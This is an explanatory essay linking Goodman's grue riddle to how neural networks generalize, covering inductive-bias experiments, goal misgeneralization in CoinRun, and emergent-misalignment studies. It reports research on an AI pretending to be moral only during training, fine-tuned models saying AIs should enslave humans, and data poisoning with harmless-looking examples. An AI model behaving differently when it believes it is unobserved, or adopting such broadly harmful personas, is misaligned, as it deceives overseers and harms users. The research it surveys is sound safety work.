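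The theorem therefore starts by assuming most of the answer to the riddle. It is still useful, because people often know a good deal about which features matter. If a zoologist tells the developers that the colour of a corner pixel has no bearing on the species, they can use the theorem to work out what follows for any network that ignores that pixel. The assurance is only as reliable as the zoologist's knowledge. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a lowest-degree learner never uses a feature that was constant in training, so it must fail whenever the truth depends on that feature. For example, someone who has examined leaves only in July and prefers rules that leave out the date will be wrong about the colour of leaves in October.

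Aaronson and colleagues took up the subject because of a case where this knowledge is missing. An AI system trained on examples of moral behaviour might learn "be moral" or "pretend to be moral while being trained". The second rule uses an extra feature, whether training is still going on, so a preference for sparsity counts against it. But the theorem's guarantee applies only if the system ignores that feature. If the system can tell training from use, tests during training cannot show whether it ignores the feature, just as they could not separate "safe" from "saferous".

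## Entrenchment, and what pretraining does to a model's preferences

The length of a description and the number of features it uses both depend on the vocabulary a learner starts with. Goodman accepted this, and he based his solution to the riddle on how people have used their predicates rather than on how they define them. People had made a great many predictions using "green" but none using "grue" before Goodman introduced the word.

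### Goodman's rules

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman first removes the hypotheses that the evidence can deal with by itself. A hypothesis is a candidate for projection only if it is:

- **supported**: at least one examined case fits it
- **unviolated**: no examined case contradicts it
- **unexhausted**: some of its cases remain unexamined

Before *t*, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit the evidence. Goodman separates them by entrenchment, which depends on how often people have projected a predicate or any other predicate true of the same things. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things rather than the word, so the French word "vert" is as well entrenched as "green", and so is the clumsy phrase a grue-speaker would need to translate "green". The symmetry argument shows that we can swap the definitions of "green" and "grue", but this doesn't change the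 fact that people have projected "green" far more often.

Entrenchment also differs from familiarity. People often mention that someone was born on a Tuesday but hardly ever predict anything from it, so "born on a Tuesday" is familiar but poorly entrenched.

Goodman revised the main rule in 1970 with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler. In their version, one candidate **overrides** another if the two conflict and the first is better entrenched and does not conflict with a third that is even better entrenched. "All emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue" because the two differ only in their last word, and "green" has a far longer record. A candidate is projectible if every candidate that conflicts with it is overridden. When two conflicting candidates are about equally well entrenched, neither is projectible.

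That last case covers the network that saw only cows on grass and camels on sand. "Cow" and "grass" both have long records, so Goodman's rules favour neither way of labelling the photos, and the developers need more photos.

A newly coined predicate has no record of past projections, but Goodman allows it to inherit entrenchment from a "parent" predicate, which applies to classes of things. When Clemens Winkler discovered germanium in 1886, nobody had projected "germanium". But chemists had often projected the properties of one sample of an element to all its samples, and "chemical element" applies to the class of germanium samples. So they had good reason to expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature as the first.

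### Habit and justification

Critics have often called the theory too conservative, because a rule that favours old predicates seems to leave no room for new science. Goodman answered that the rule applies only when two hypotheses conflict and one is much better entrenched. New predicates can also inherit entrenchment, and evidence can rule out a hypothesis however well entrenched it is, as Europeans' sightings of black swans in Australia ruled out "all swans are white". This answers most of the objection, but the rule would still favour an old theory over a new one that fits the existing data equally well, until someone ran a test to decide between them.

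The theory also looks circular, because it uses past inductions to decide which inductions to make next. It would be circular as a proof that entrenched predicates will keep working, but Goodman only wanted a rule that sorts valid inductions from invalid ones. A modified version of his rule ("prefer the better entrenched predicate before *t* and the worse entrenched one afterwards") still fits everything people have done so far. Goodman could reply that his own rule excludes the modified one, but that would satisfy only someone who already accepts his rule.

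The most serious objection is that the theory describes a habit without justifying it. Goodman's reply relied on his comparison with deduction, in which rules and accepted inferences justify each other by mutual adjustment. He held that the right predicates are the entrenched ones because entrenchment makes them right. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a community that had always projected "grue" would be just as right to expect blue emeralds as we are to expect green ones.

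Few philosophers have adopted the theory. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argued early on that it does not solve the riddle. In *A Query on Entrenchment*, Creath granted that Goodman and his associates had defended it ingeniously, but raised a further obstacle to applying it.

### Bags of marbles

Goodman's idea of an **overhypothesis** has lasted better. Suppose a stack contains many bags of marbles. Someone empties several and finds that each holds marbles of a single colour, black in some and white in others. They then draw one black marble from another bag in the stack. A single marble is usually weak evidence about a whole bag, but here they can be fairly confident that the rest are black. Their confidence comes from a broader generalization, "every bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour", which is an overhypothesis of "all the marbles in this bag are black".

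In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) start from the claim that inductive learning is impossible without overhypotheses. They hold that some overhypotheses must be innate and use a statistical model to explain how a learner could acquire the rest. As *Hierarchical generalization* explains, the model learns about individual bags and about bags in general at the same time.

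Two numbers describe bags in general. One is β, the average proportion of black marbles across all bags. The other is α, which controls how mixed each bag is. When α is small, almost every bag holds one colour, and when it is large, every bag is close to the average mixture. If *k* of the *n* marbles drawn from a bag are black, then the probability that the next one is black is

(*k* + αβ) / (*n* + α)

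The full model considers every value of α and β, but two values of α are enough to show how it works. Suppose β is 1/2 and α is either 0.1 ("single-colour bags") or 10 ("mixed bags"), with equal probability at first. After one black marble from a new bag, the formula gives 1.05/1.1, or about 95 per cent, if α is 0.1, and 6/11, or about 55 per cent, if α is 10. A learner with no other experience averages the two and gets 75 per cent.

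Now let the learner draw five marbles from each of three other bags first. The probability of drawing five blacks in a row is 0.453 if α is 0.1 and 0.063 if α is 10, and the same goes for five whites. Each single-colour bag therefore multiplies the odds on α = 0.1 by about 7.2. Three such bags multiply them by about 372:

| Earlier bags | Odds, single-colour to mixed | Chance that the second marble from the new bag is black, if the first is |
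|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| Three bags, each with five marbles of one colour | 372 to 1 | 95% |
| Three bags, each with three of one colour and two of the other | 1 to 2,530 | 55% |

In every row, the evidence from the new bag is one black marble. The learner generalizes from it differently depending on what the other bags were like.

This is a good account of how experience can change an inductive bias, but experience can't rule out a grue-like hypothesis about α. Suppose that α is 0.1 for every bag opened so far and 10 for the next one. This hypothesis gives the earlier draws the same probability as "α is always 0.1", so those draws can't change the odds between the two, however many bags have been opened. The model excludes the grue-like hypothesis only because it has a built-in assumption that a single α governs all the bags. That assumption plays the same role as one of the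 innate overhypotheses that Kemp and colleagues say a learner needs.

### A test without an example

Children seem to learn overhypotheses about words, for example that objects with the same name have the same shape. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a 2002 study in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape. Afterwards, they also applied other new names to objects of the same shape.

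Cacioli looked for the same ability in small transformers, training them on an invented language with sentences like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The word "mundi" stands for a shape that all blickets share, while their colour and texture vary. The models always preferred the right shape word to a wrong one for nouns in the training data, but did so only 50 to 52 per cent of the time for new nouns. Cacioli concluded that they had memorized examples without forming the overhypothesis.

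That conclusion does not follow, because in the main test the models had to choose between two shape words for a new noun without being given an example of it. A learner who was certain that all "zulls" share a shape would still not know which shape, and so would also score 50 per cent. In the same way, someone who knows that every bag holds a single colour can't name the colour of a bag they haven't opened.

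In a follow-up, Cacioli did show the models one sentence about a zull. The average rank of the right shape word among the models' predictions then improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models had not connected the shape with zulls. This was a fairer test, but the models' internal representations of the new nouns had never been trained and were nearly identical, so the models could hardly tell a zull from any other new noun. Whether such models can learn overhypotheses remains open.

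### Entrenchment in a network

During **pretraining**, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, before developers adapt it to a particular task. The model might acquire something like entrenched predicates in two ways. It might pick them up from the text, which is partly a record of human projections, since people write down what they expect and why. It might also develop them through its own predictions, because each correct prediction strengthens the features used to make it. In either case, how often a word occurs is not the right measure of entrenchment, because a predicate can be common but rarely projected, like "born on a Tuesday".

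When networks were trained from scratch on ambiguous data, the rule they learned depended on details of their design. An experiment could test whether pretraining creates entrenchment. If it does, more pretraining should change which rule a network learns, even after the network can recognize the features behind both rules.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran this experiment on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They pretrained twelve models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also used the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on twenty tasks in which a linguistic rule and a surface rule gave the same label to every example. In one task, every sentence with the label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They then tested the models on sentences to which the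 two rules gave different labels.

Most models could learn either kind of feature when the labels left no doubt. The exceptions were two of the four linguistic features, which models needed about 100 million words of pretraining to learn well. Yet on the ambiguous tasks only the published model showed a consistent preference for linguistic rules, and even it often chose the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1 per cent of the training examples with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule:

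| Words of pretraining | Share of deciding examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly winning at 0% |

These models are six years old and tiny by current standards, but the order in which they learned is still informative. They could recognize the features early in the process but did not rely on them until late.

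It is less clear that the models acquired *human* preferences. Their choices depended heavily on which two rules were being compared. Most models preferred linguistic rules to a rule about sentence length without any help, but strongly preferred a rule about capital letters to linguistic ones. If every sentence labelled 1 were in title case, most people would probably go by the capitals too. Warstadt and colleagues did not compare the models with people, so what they call a "linguistic bias" may not match human preferences. The published model was also trained on news and other web text that the others were not, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

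### The same grammar in another language

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* provides a sharper test, using paired Wikipedia training sets that have the same amount of text and differ only in content. In one set of each pair, half of the sentences support hierarchical rules, as in "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where the verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun. The other set has no such sentences. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on one set or the other, then trained all of them on English text without such sentences and tested them on English.

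If a preference for hierarchical rules had become entrenched in the first language, it should have carried over. A little of it did. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from having seen the evidence in the first language:

| First language | Gain, shared word pieces | Gain, no shared word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 1.04 | 0.14 |
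| Japanese | 0.53 | −0.26 |

Even the best group, with English as both languages, reached only 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a second, smaller test made from natural sentences, only the English result was clear, and the German figure was negative.

The last column bears directly on Goodman's theory. A language model receives text as numerical codes for words and parts of words. For this column, the researchers gave the second language new codes. In the English row, the second language was also English, so only the codes changed, and the model's preference almost vanished. In Goodman's theory, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, so it would survive such a change. What these networks had learned seems to have been tied to particular codes.

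That may be too harsh. The researchers had frozen most of each network before the second stage, so only its representations of individual codes could change. The network also had to work out from the text alone which new code matched which old one, which would be hard for a person given a novel in cipher. When the two versions of English shared just 1,000 codes, the gain recovered to 5.76 points. So the preference can extend to new words if there are enough familiar ones to connect them to.

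### Reading as much as a child

Children also have to extend grammatical patterns to sentences they have rarely or never heard. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, tested four such patterns. They trained models on roughly the amount and kind of language a young child encounters, mainly transcribed speech, after removing the sentences that directly distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. They then checked, over many pairs of sentences, whether the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

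One pattern is the yes-or-no question. Another is the rule that "herself" must refer to the right nearby noun. The third concerns places from which a question word cannot move, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The fourth is the contraction "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" Transformers scored as follows:

| Training text | Yes-or-no questions | "Herself" and "himself" | Question-word movement | "Wanna" |
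|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, deciding sentences removed | 55.7% | 52.8% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| 50 million words, deciding sentences removed | 53.8% | 65.1% | 72.2% | 84.9% |
| 100 million words, nothing removed | 51.9% | 73.1% | 81.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of mostly written text | 78.7% | 77.5% | 95.1% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so indirect evidence was enough to move the models towards the right rule in every case, though only slightly for some. Restoring the deciding sentences at their natural rate, below 0.3 per cent, made no consistent difference. Children, by contrast, reliably form the difficult questions correctly from about age four and a half, although the tests are too different for an exact comparison.

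More training text helped with three of the patterns, but child-sized models got no better at yes-or-no questions. GPT-2, which was trained on far more text than any of the others, did worse than chance on "wanna". Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom write the word. A model's habits come from the part of human practice recorded in its training text, which can leave out things that four-year-olds know. Much larger models have mostly closed this gap, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on every part of the benchmark.

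Yang and colleagues also tried three changes meant to give small transformers a head start. One was to train the model on strings of nested brackets, to expose it to hierarchy before training it on English. The changes improved grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four patterns. These networks seem to inherit preferences from a more abstract parent less readily than Winkler's contemporaries did.

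### Which things are "wudsy"?

In all these tests, the preferred rule comes from a linguist. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) instead compared models directly with people. In their task, a learner sees a few objects at a time, such as a medium blue rectangle, and has to say which are "wudsy". The learner then gets the correct answers and moves on to the next set. Across 112 tasks, the hidden rule ranged from "blue" to "the same colour as another object".

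By the last quarter of each task, people were right 83.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4 81.3 per cent and Gemma, a small open model from Google, 84.0 per cent. But learners with similar scores can be using different rules. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, the answer matched the labels it had given about 96 per cent of the time, so it probably described what the model was doing fairly well. On the simpler tasks, however, the final stated rule was equivalent to the true one only 44 per cent of the time. For "blue or green", GPT-4 gave "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle", which fits 95 per cent of the labels it had seen but wrongly excludes blue circles. It never correctly stated a rule that compares an object with the others in its set.

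GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better. We also don't know whether people do better than GPT-4, because their descriptions of their rules were too vague to score. Loo and colleagues suggest that people too may patch a rule together as new cases come in.

Loo and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma in two ways. The copy trained on people's answers, including their mistakes, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in human responses to new lists of objects. The copy trained on the correct answers was 92.7 per cent accurate, well above people's accuracy, but accounted for only 57.6 per cent of that variation. The human-like habits carried over to twenty rules left out of the training, which used mostly familiar parts in new combinations, but not to rules about which colour was in the majority, an idea that none of the training rules contained.

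### Borrowed warrant

On Goodman's account, people's past practice can justify a model's inductions. An induction is valid if it accords with established practice, and whoever makes it need not have established that practice. A child who has just learned the word "green" is entitled to project it because other people have projected it before, and a model is entitled to project it for the same reason.

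But this covers only the cases in which the model's choice agrees with the human one, and the experiments don't show that it generally does. A preference can disappear when the codes change, and a model can match people's scores while using a rule that leaves out blue circles. Borrowing also doesn't help where people have no settled practice, or where two well-entrenched predicates conflict, as "cow" and "grass" do.

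Anyone who expects a justified prediction to be probably true will want more than agreement with habit. Entrenched predicates have some further support, because people tend to give up predicates that keep failing. W. V. Quine added that evolution may have shaped our sense of which things are alike. By ordinary scientific standards, a predicate that has survived centuries of use deserves more trust than an untried one. Its track record still can't rule out a grue-like rival that fits the same past cases.

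Text is a poor record of which predicates survived, though. Astrologers have projected "born under Leo" for about two thousand years, and a network that learns to predict text learns to continue both horoscopes and chemistry textbooks. Goodman's requirement that a hypothesis be unviolated would exclude most horoscopes that make definite predictions. Pretraining has no such requirement. It rewards a network for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. The same conflict appears on a small scale in Gemma, where the version that best matched people was not the one most often right.

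If developers have good evidence that a model projects the same predicate as people do in some domain, they can rely on its extrapolations there about as much as they would rely on a person's. The fact that the model was trained on people's writing about that domain is much weaker evidence, because a model can recognize a feature long before it relies on that feature.

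## Narrow and broad lessons from the same fine-tuning data

Training data can leave open what a system pursues and how it behaves, as well as how it labels photos. In an early demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of each level and runs past enemies and obstacles. They used **reinforcement learning**, which adjusts a program (the "agent") so that its actions earn more reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else.

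### The coin at the right-hand end

During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" both fitted every reward the agent received. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent keeps its skills after a distribution shift but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

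An agent can often get the coin without having learned to pursue it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it by accident in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

"Go right" is a shortcut rather than a bent predicate like "grue", and developers can rule it out by adding a few well-chosen training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to seek them anywhere. Training needed more variety in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese. The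 cheese was originally always near the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. We can call "go right" a mistake because the developers wanted the coin, but the rewards in this maze did not determine whether the agent should look for yellow things or for lines.

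### Insecure code

A language model already has many habits when fine-tuning starts, so it could learn a much wider range of lessons from the same examples. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazis. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that it gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this **emergent misalignment**.

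The training examples fit a narrow lesson, "put security flaws in code", and a broad one, "harm the user". Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the same work, compared the model with others trained on different data:

| Training data | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw left unmentioned | Yes |
| Secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, giving a reason | Almost none |
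| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost none |
| Number sequences that include numbers like 666 | Yes, if the format of the question resembles the training data |

The assistant supplies the same code in the first and third rows, but the code suggests malice if the assistant hides the flaw and helpfulness if the user asked for it. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the requested flaws also gives harmful answers when a question contains cues from the training prompts, so this control is less clean than it first looked.

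The effect also occurs without code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not by training it on correct advice about the same subjects. Reinforcement learning also produced it, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad examples to imitate. A score carries little information, so Wang and colleagues infer that the broad lesson is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

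Superficial properties of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of the effect to a difference in answer length.

### Old names for birds

Models can also learn broad lessons that aren't malicious. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 examples. Each example paired a request for a bird species with a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The names came from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). After this training, the model behaved on other subjects, too, as if it were the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. Betley and colleagues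 call this **weird generalization** and regard emergent misalignment as one instance of it.

How often fine-tuning teaches the broad lesson depends on the model. Clarke and colleagues note that the original team found a much weaker effect in open-weight models. When Clarke's team trained two small open models on archaic names alone, at most 10 per cent of the answers to general questions seemed to come from the nineteenth century.

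Betley and colleagues found similar effects with other data. A model trained to use the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, trained to name only Israeli dishes, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model, features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features related to Israeli food had not. The team also showed that an attacker could use this kind of generalization to poison training data with examples that each look harmless.

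Their explanation of the bird result uses Bayes' theorem. Let *D* be the bird data, and compare three hypotheses about the assistant. It could be modern, it could belong to the nineteenth century throughout (*H*), or it could belong to the nineteenth century only when someone asks about birds (*B*). A modern assistant would almost never give nothing but archaic names, so the data count heavily against the first hypothesis. But *H* and *B* predict the same answers about birds, so *P*(*D* | *H*) = *P*(*D* | *B*), and therefore

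*P*(*H* | *D*) / *P*(*B* | *D*) = *P*(*H*) / *P*(*B*)

As with green and grue, if *H* starts out a hundred times as probable as *B*, it stays that way however many bird names the data contain. Something other than the data must favour *H*. Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning penalizes *B* for being more complicated. They also suggest that GPT-4.1 had been trained on many texts by nineteenth-century writers and none by anyone who wrote like one only when naming birds. They acknowledge that explaining the result afterwards is different from predicting it.

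### Forcing a model to learn the narrow lesson

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, which Soligo, Turner and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, investigates why training does not favour the narrow lesson. An earlier update from the same team, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions, and that about 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

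When the team mixed in good advice on other subjects, so that only one example in six was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. When they diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow lesson either.

The team then trained the model on bad medical advice while penalizing it for departing from the original model's predictions on other subjects. They measured the departure with the KL divergence, which quantifies how far two sets of probabilities differ. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model can therefore learn the narrow lesson, but in this experiment it needed information about cases that the medical data did not cover.

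Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions for efficiency, meaning how well each fits the medical data for a given size of change to the model. The broad solution fitted better with a smaller change. They also tested stability by replacing *x*, the change that training made, with √(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*, where *y* is a change at right angles to *x* and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution deteriorated faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned. The broad solution also changed the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did.

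The broad solution fits the *medical* data better, which is odd because both lessons lead to the same medical answers. In the discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggests that a narrow model has to check whether a question is medical, and that this check sometimes fails. Even rare failures can raise the average loss sharply, because training measures loss by the logarithm of a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. The narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95 per cent of the questions, but only 0.0001 on the 5 per cent where its check fails. The narrow model does better on almost every question, yet its average loss is 1.36 bits. Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and the team had not yet tested the idea. If the researcher's suggestion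 is right, the two lessons fit the data equally well only in an ideal model.

The ICLR paper reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey. According to The Decoder, AI safety researchers surveyed before the original paper came out rated the actual results as highly surprising.

### Which lesson resembles "grue"?

The narrow lesson, "nineteenth-century when asked about birds, modern otherwise", resembles "grue" because it changes at the edge of the training data. The broad lesson, "nineteenth-century", does not change there. A model that learns the broad lesson has generalized as we do when we infer that all emeralds are green, but the experts did not expect it.

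Perhaps they were thinking of fine-tuning as a change to an existing model, in which case the narrow lesson is "change the bird names and leave everything else alone", and the broad one requires many further changes. Goodman's symmetry argument applies here too, because which lesson looks artificial depends on whether our basic terms describe kinds of task or kinds of speaker. Soligo and colleagues similarly observe that people do not class bad medical advice with talk of world domination.

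Developers often want a model to apply what it learns in only one context. A hospital might train a model to use technical terms in notes to doctors and plain words in letters to patients. If all the training examples were notes to doctors, the right rule to learn would still be "technical to doctors, plain to patients", even though, like "grue", it treats cases outside the examples differently.

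The comparison with emeralds also has a limit. An unexamined emerald has a colour whatever anyone wants, so predicting the wrong colour is a factual error. No such fact determines which character a model should take from a list of bird names. A developer building a tool for historical novelists may want the broad lesson, while one building a bird guide will want the narrow one. Whether the regularity is projectible therefore depends partly on the purpose of the training.

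A model can learn a restriction that no developer wants. Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful examples with good ones and found that the resulting models behaved well on standard tests but still gave harmful answers when a question resembled the harmful examples. The good examples ruled out "always be harmful", but the models still learned more than the narrow task. In those contexts, they gave answers worse than anything in the training data.

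### A simpler lesson or a more probable character?

Networks may learn the broad lesson because it is simpler and they are generally biased towards simple functions, or because pretraining made some characters, or "personas", more probable than others. The efficiency measurements cannot separate these explanations, because a high prior probability could itself make the broad lesson efficient. If a model has read about many villains, for example, a small change to its weights may be enough to make it imitate one. Betley and colleagues likewise note that a penalty on complexity can be regarded as a prior.

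An experiment on pretraining could test whether simplicity or the prior probability of the character better explains the results. Researchers could add stories about people who speak like Victorians only when naming birds to one model's pretraining text, add the same amount of other text to a second model's, and then fine-tune both on the bird data. If only the first model learned the narrow lesson, prior probability would be the better explanation. If both learned the broad one, that would favour simplicity. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no pretraining experiments and that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis.

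The content of the pretraining text is unlikely to fully explain whether a model learns a narrow or broad lesson from fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment varies between versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. In Yang and Park's experiment with cities, models with the same pretraining data generalized very differently after fine-tuning.

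Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for personas. They found a feature inside GPT-4o that responds to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained base models, which have not been trained as assistants. One seems to have associated what it learned with a particular speaker. It gave misaligned answers 58 per cent of the time when the training text attributed the insecure code to an "Assistant", but only 6 per cent when it attributed the code to "User_2".

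The base-model result also counts against *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, which proposes that fine-tuning merely breaks the controls developers added, so the model returns to its default behaviour. Base models have no such controls, and those trained on secure code with the "Assistant" label gave misaligned answers less than 3 per cent of the time.

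*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to the persona explanation. The researchers found that a fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful the further a question was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. If the model had switched to an evil character, its answers should have been worse on every subject, and models that were instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern with distance. Rewriting the data in a different format, with the same content, also cut misalignment by about half on average.

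The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. Their results are good evidence against a character that appears equally often regardless of the question, but weaker evidence against one that appears more often when a question resembles the training data, which is what Dubiński and colleagues found.

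### Predicting how far a lesson spreads

Developers could manage without knowing the cause if they could predict the effect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject, then measured how often they gave such advice about others. The two rates lay close to a straight line after the kind of rescaling that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy:

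Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe advice 50 per cent of the time on the training subject would do so 16 per cent of the time on the new one. A model at 84 per cent would reach 31 per cent.

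To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions typically explained 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 per cent for unsafe advice. Some models did not fit. For example, one had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

Common ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large weights, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Training only the last three layers of the network lowered the slope. From medicine to DIY, it was 0.37 when those layers were trained and 0.63 when the first three were. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour spread almost completely to new subjects.

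Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found the broad lesson hard to avoid when they trained a model on risky financial advice. They varied the learning schedule, but no schedule produced a model that behaved much better in general and still fitted the data as well. They had more success predicting which questions the model would later answer badly. Its internal response to a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores afterwards.

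These methods predict how far a known trait will spread, but someone first has to choose which trait to measure. Mukherjee and colleagues needed measurements from other models on both subjects to draw the line. A developer who had just trained a model on old bird names would have had to think to ask it about the telegraph.

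## Natural kinds and predictive features people cannot see

Goodman's criterion, entrenchment, concerns how people have used a predicate. Many philosophers have instead looked for a criterion in the world. On their view, we may project "green" because green things really are alike and grue things are not. They call a group whose members are alike in this way a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that such a grouping does not depend on humans, and gives the chemical elements as the standard example.

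### Quine's sense of similarity

W. V. Quine developed this view in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He held that projectible predicates are those true of all and only the members of a kind, and that the members of a kind are similar to one another. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green emerald examined before *t* resembles a blue one first examined later, though all four are grue. Quine doubted that anyone could define similarity in simpler terms, but he thought people are born with a sense of it.

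Quine trusted our inborn sense of similarity because creatures whose expectations were usually wrong tended to die before they could reproduce. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls this sense "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection", insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. He also expected science to stop relying on it. Zoologists class the whale with the bat, even though it looks more like a shark, because their theories give them a better standard of likeness. Quine thought that a fully mature science would not need a general notion of similarity at all.

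But natural selection, like any other track record, can't rule out a grue-like sense of similarity that switches at some future *t*. Quine accepted that his argument was inductive, and saw nothing wrong with using science to explain why our inductions succeed. His argument is a good explanation for someone who already trusts biology, but it doesn't justify expecting emeralds to be green after *t*.

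### Natural properties and property clusters

In 1983, David Lewis based likeness on fundamental physics. The things in any collection share some property, but Lewis held that only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples. The longer the definition another property needs in terms of the perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is. This would break Goodman's symmetry, because the world would determine which vocabulary is basic.

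But we have no way to check which vocabulary matches the natural kinds. Physicists whose basic quantities were all defined with a switch at time *t*, as "grue" is, would have fitted the same observations. Comparing the lengths of their definitions also hardly separates "green" from "grue". A definition of "green" in terms of particles would have to describe light, surfaces and human eyes, and a definition of "grue" would add only a few clauses.

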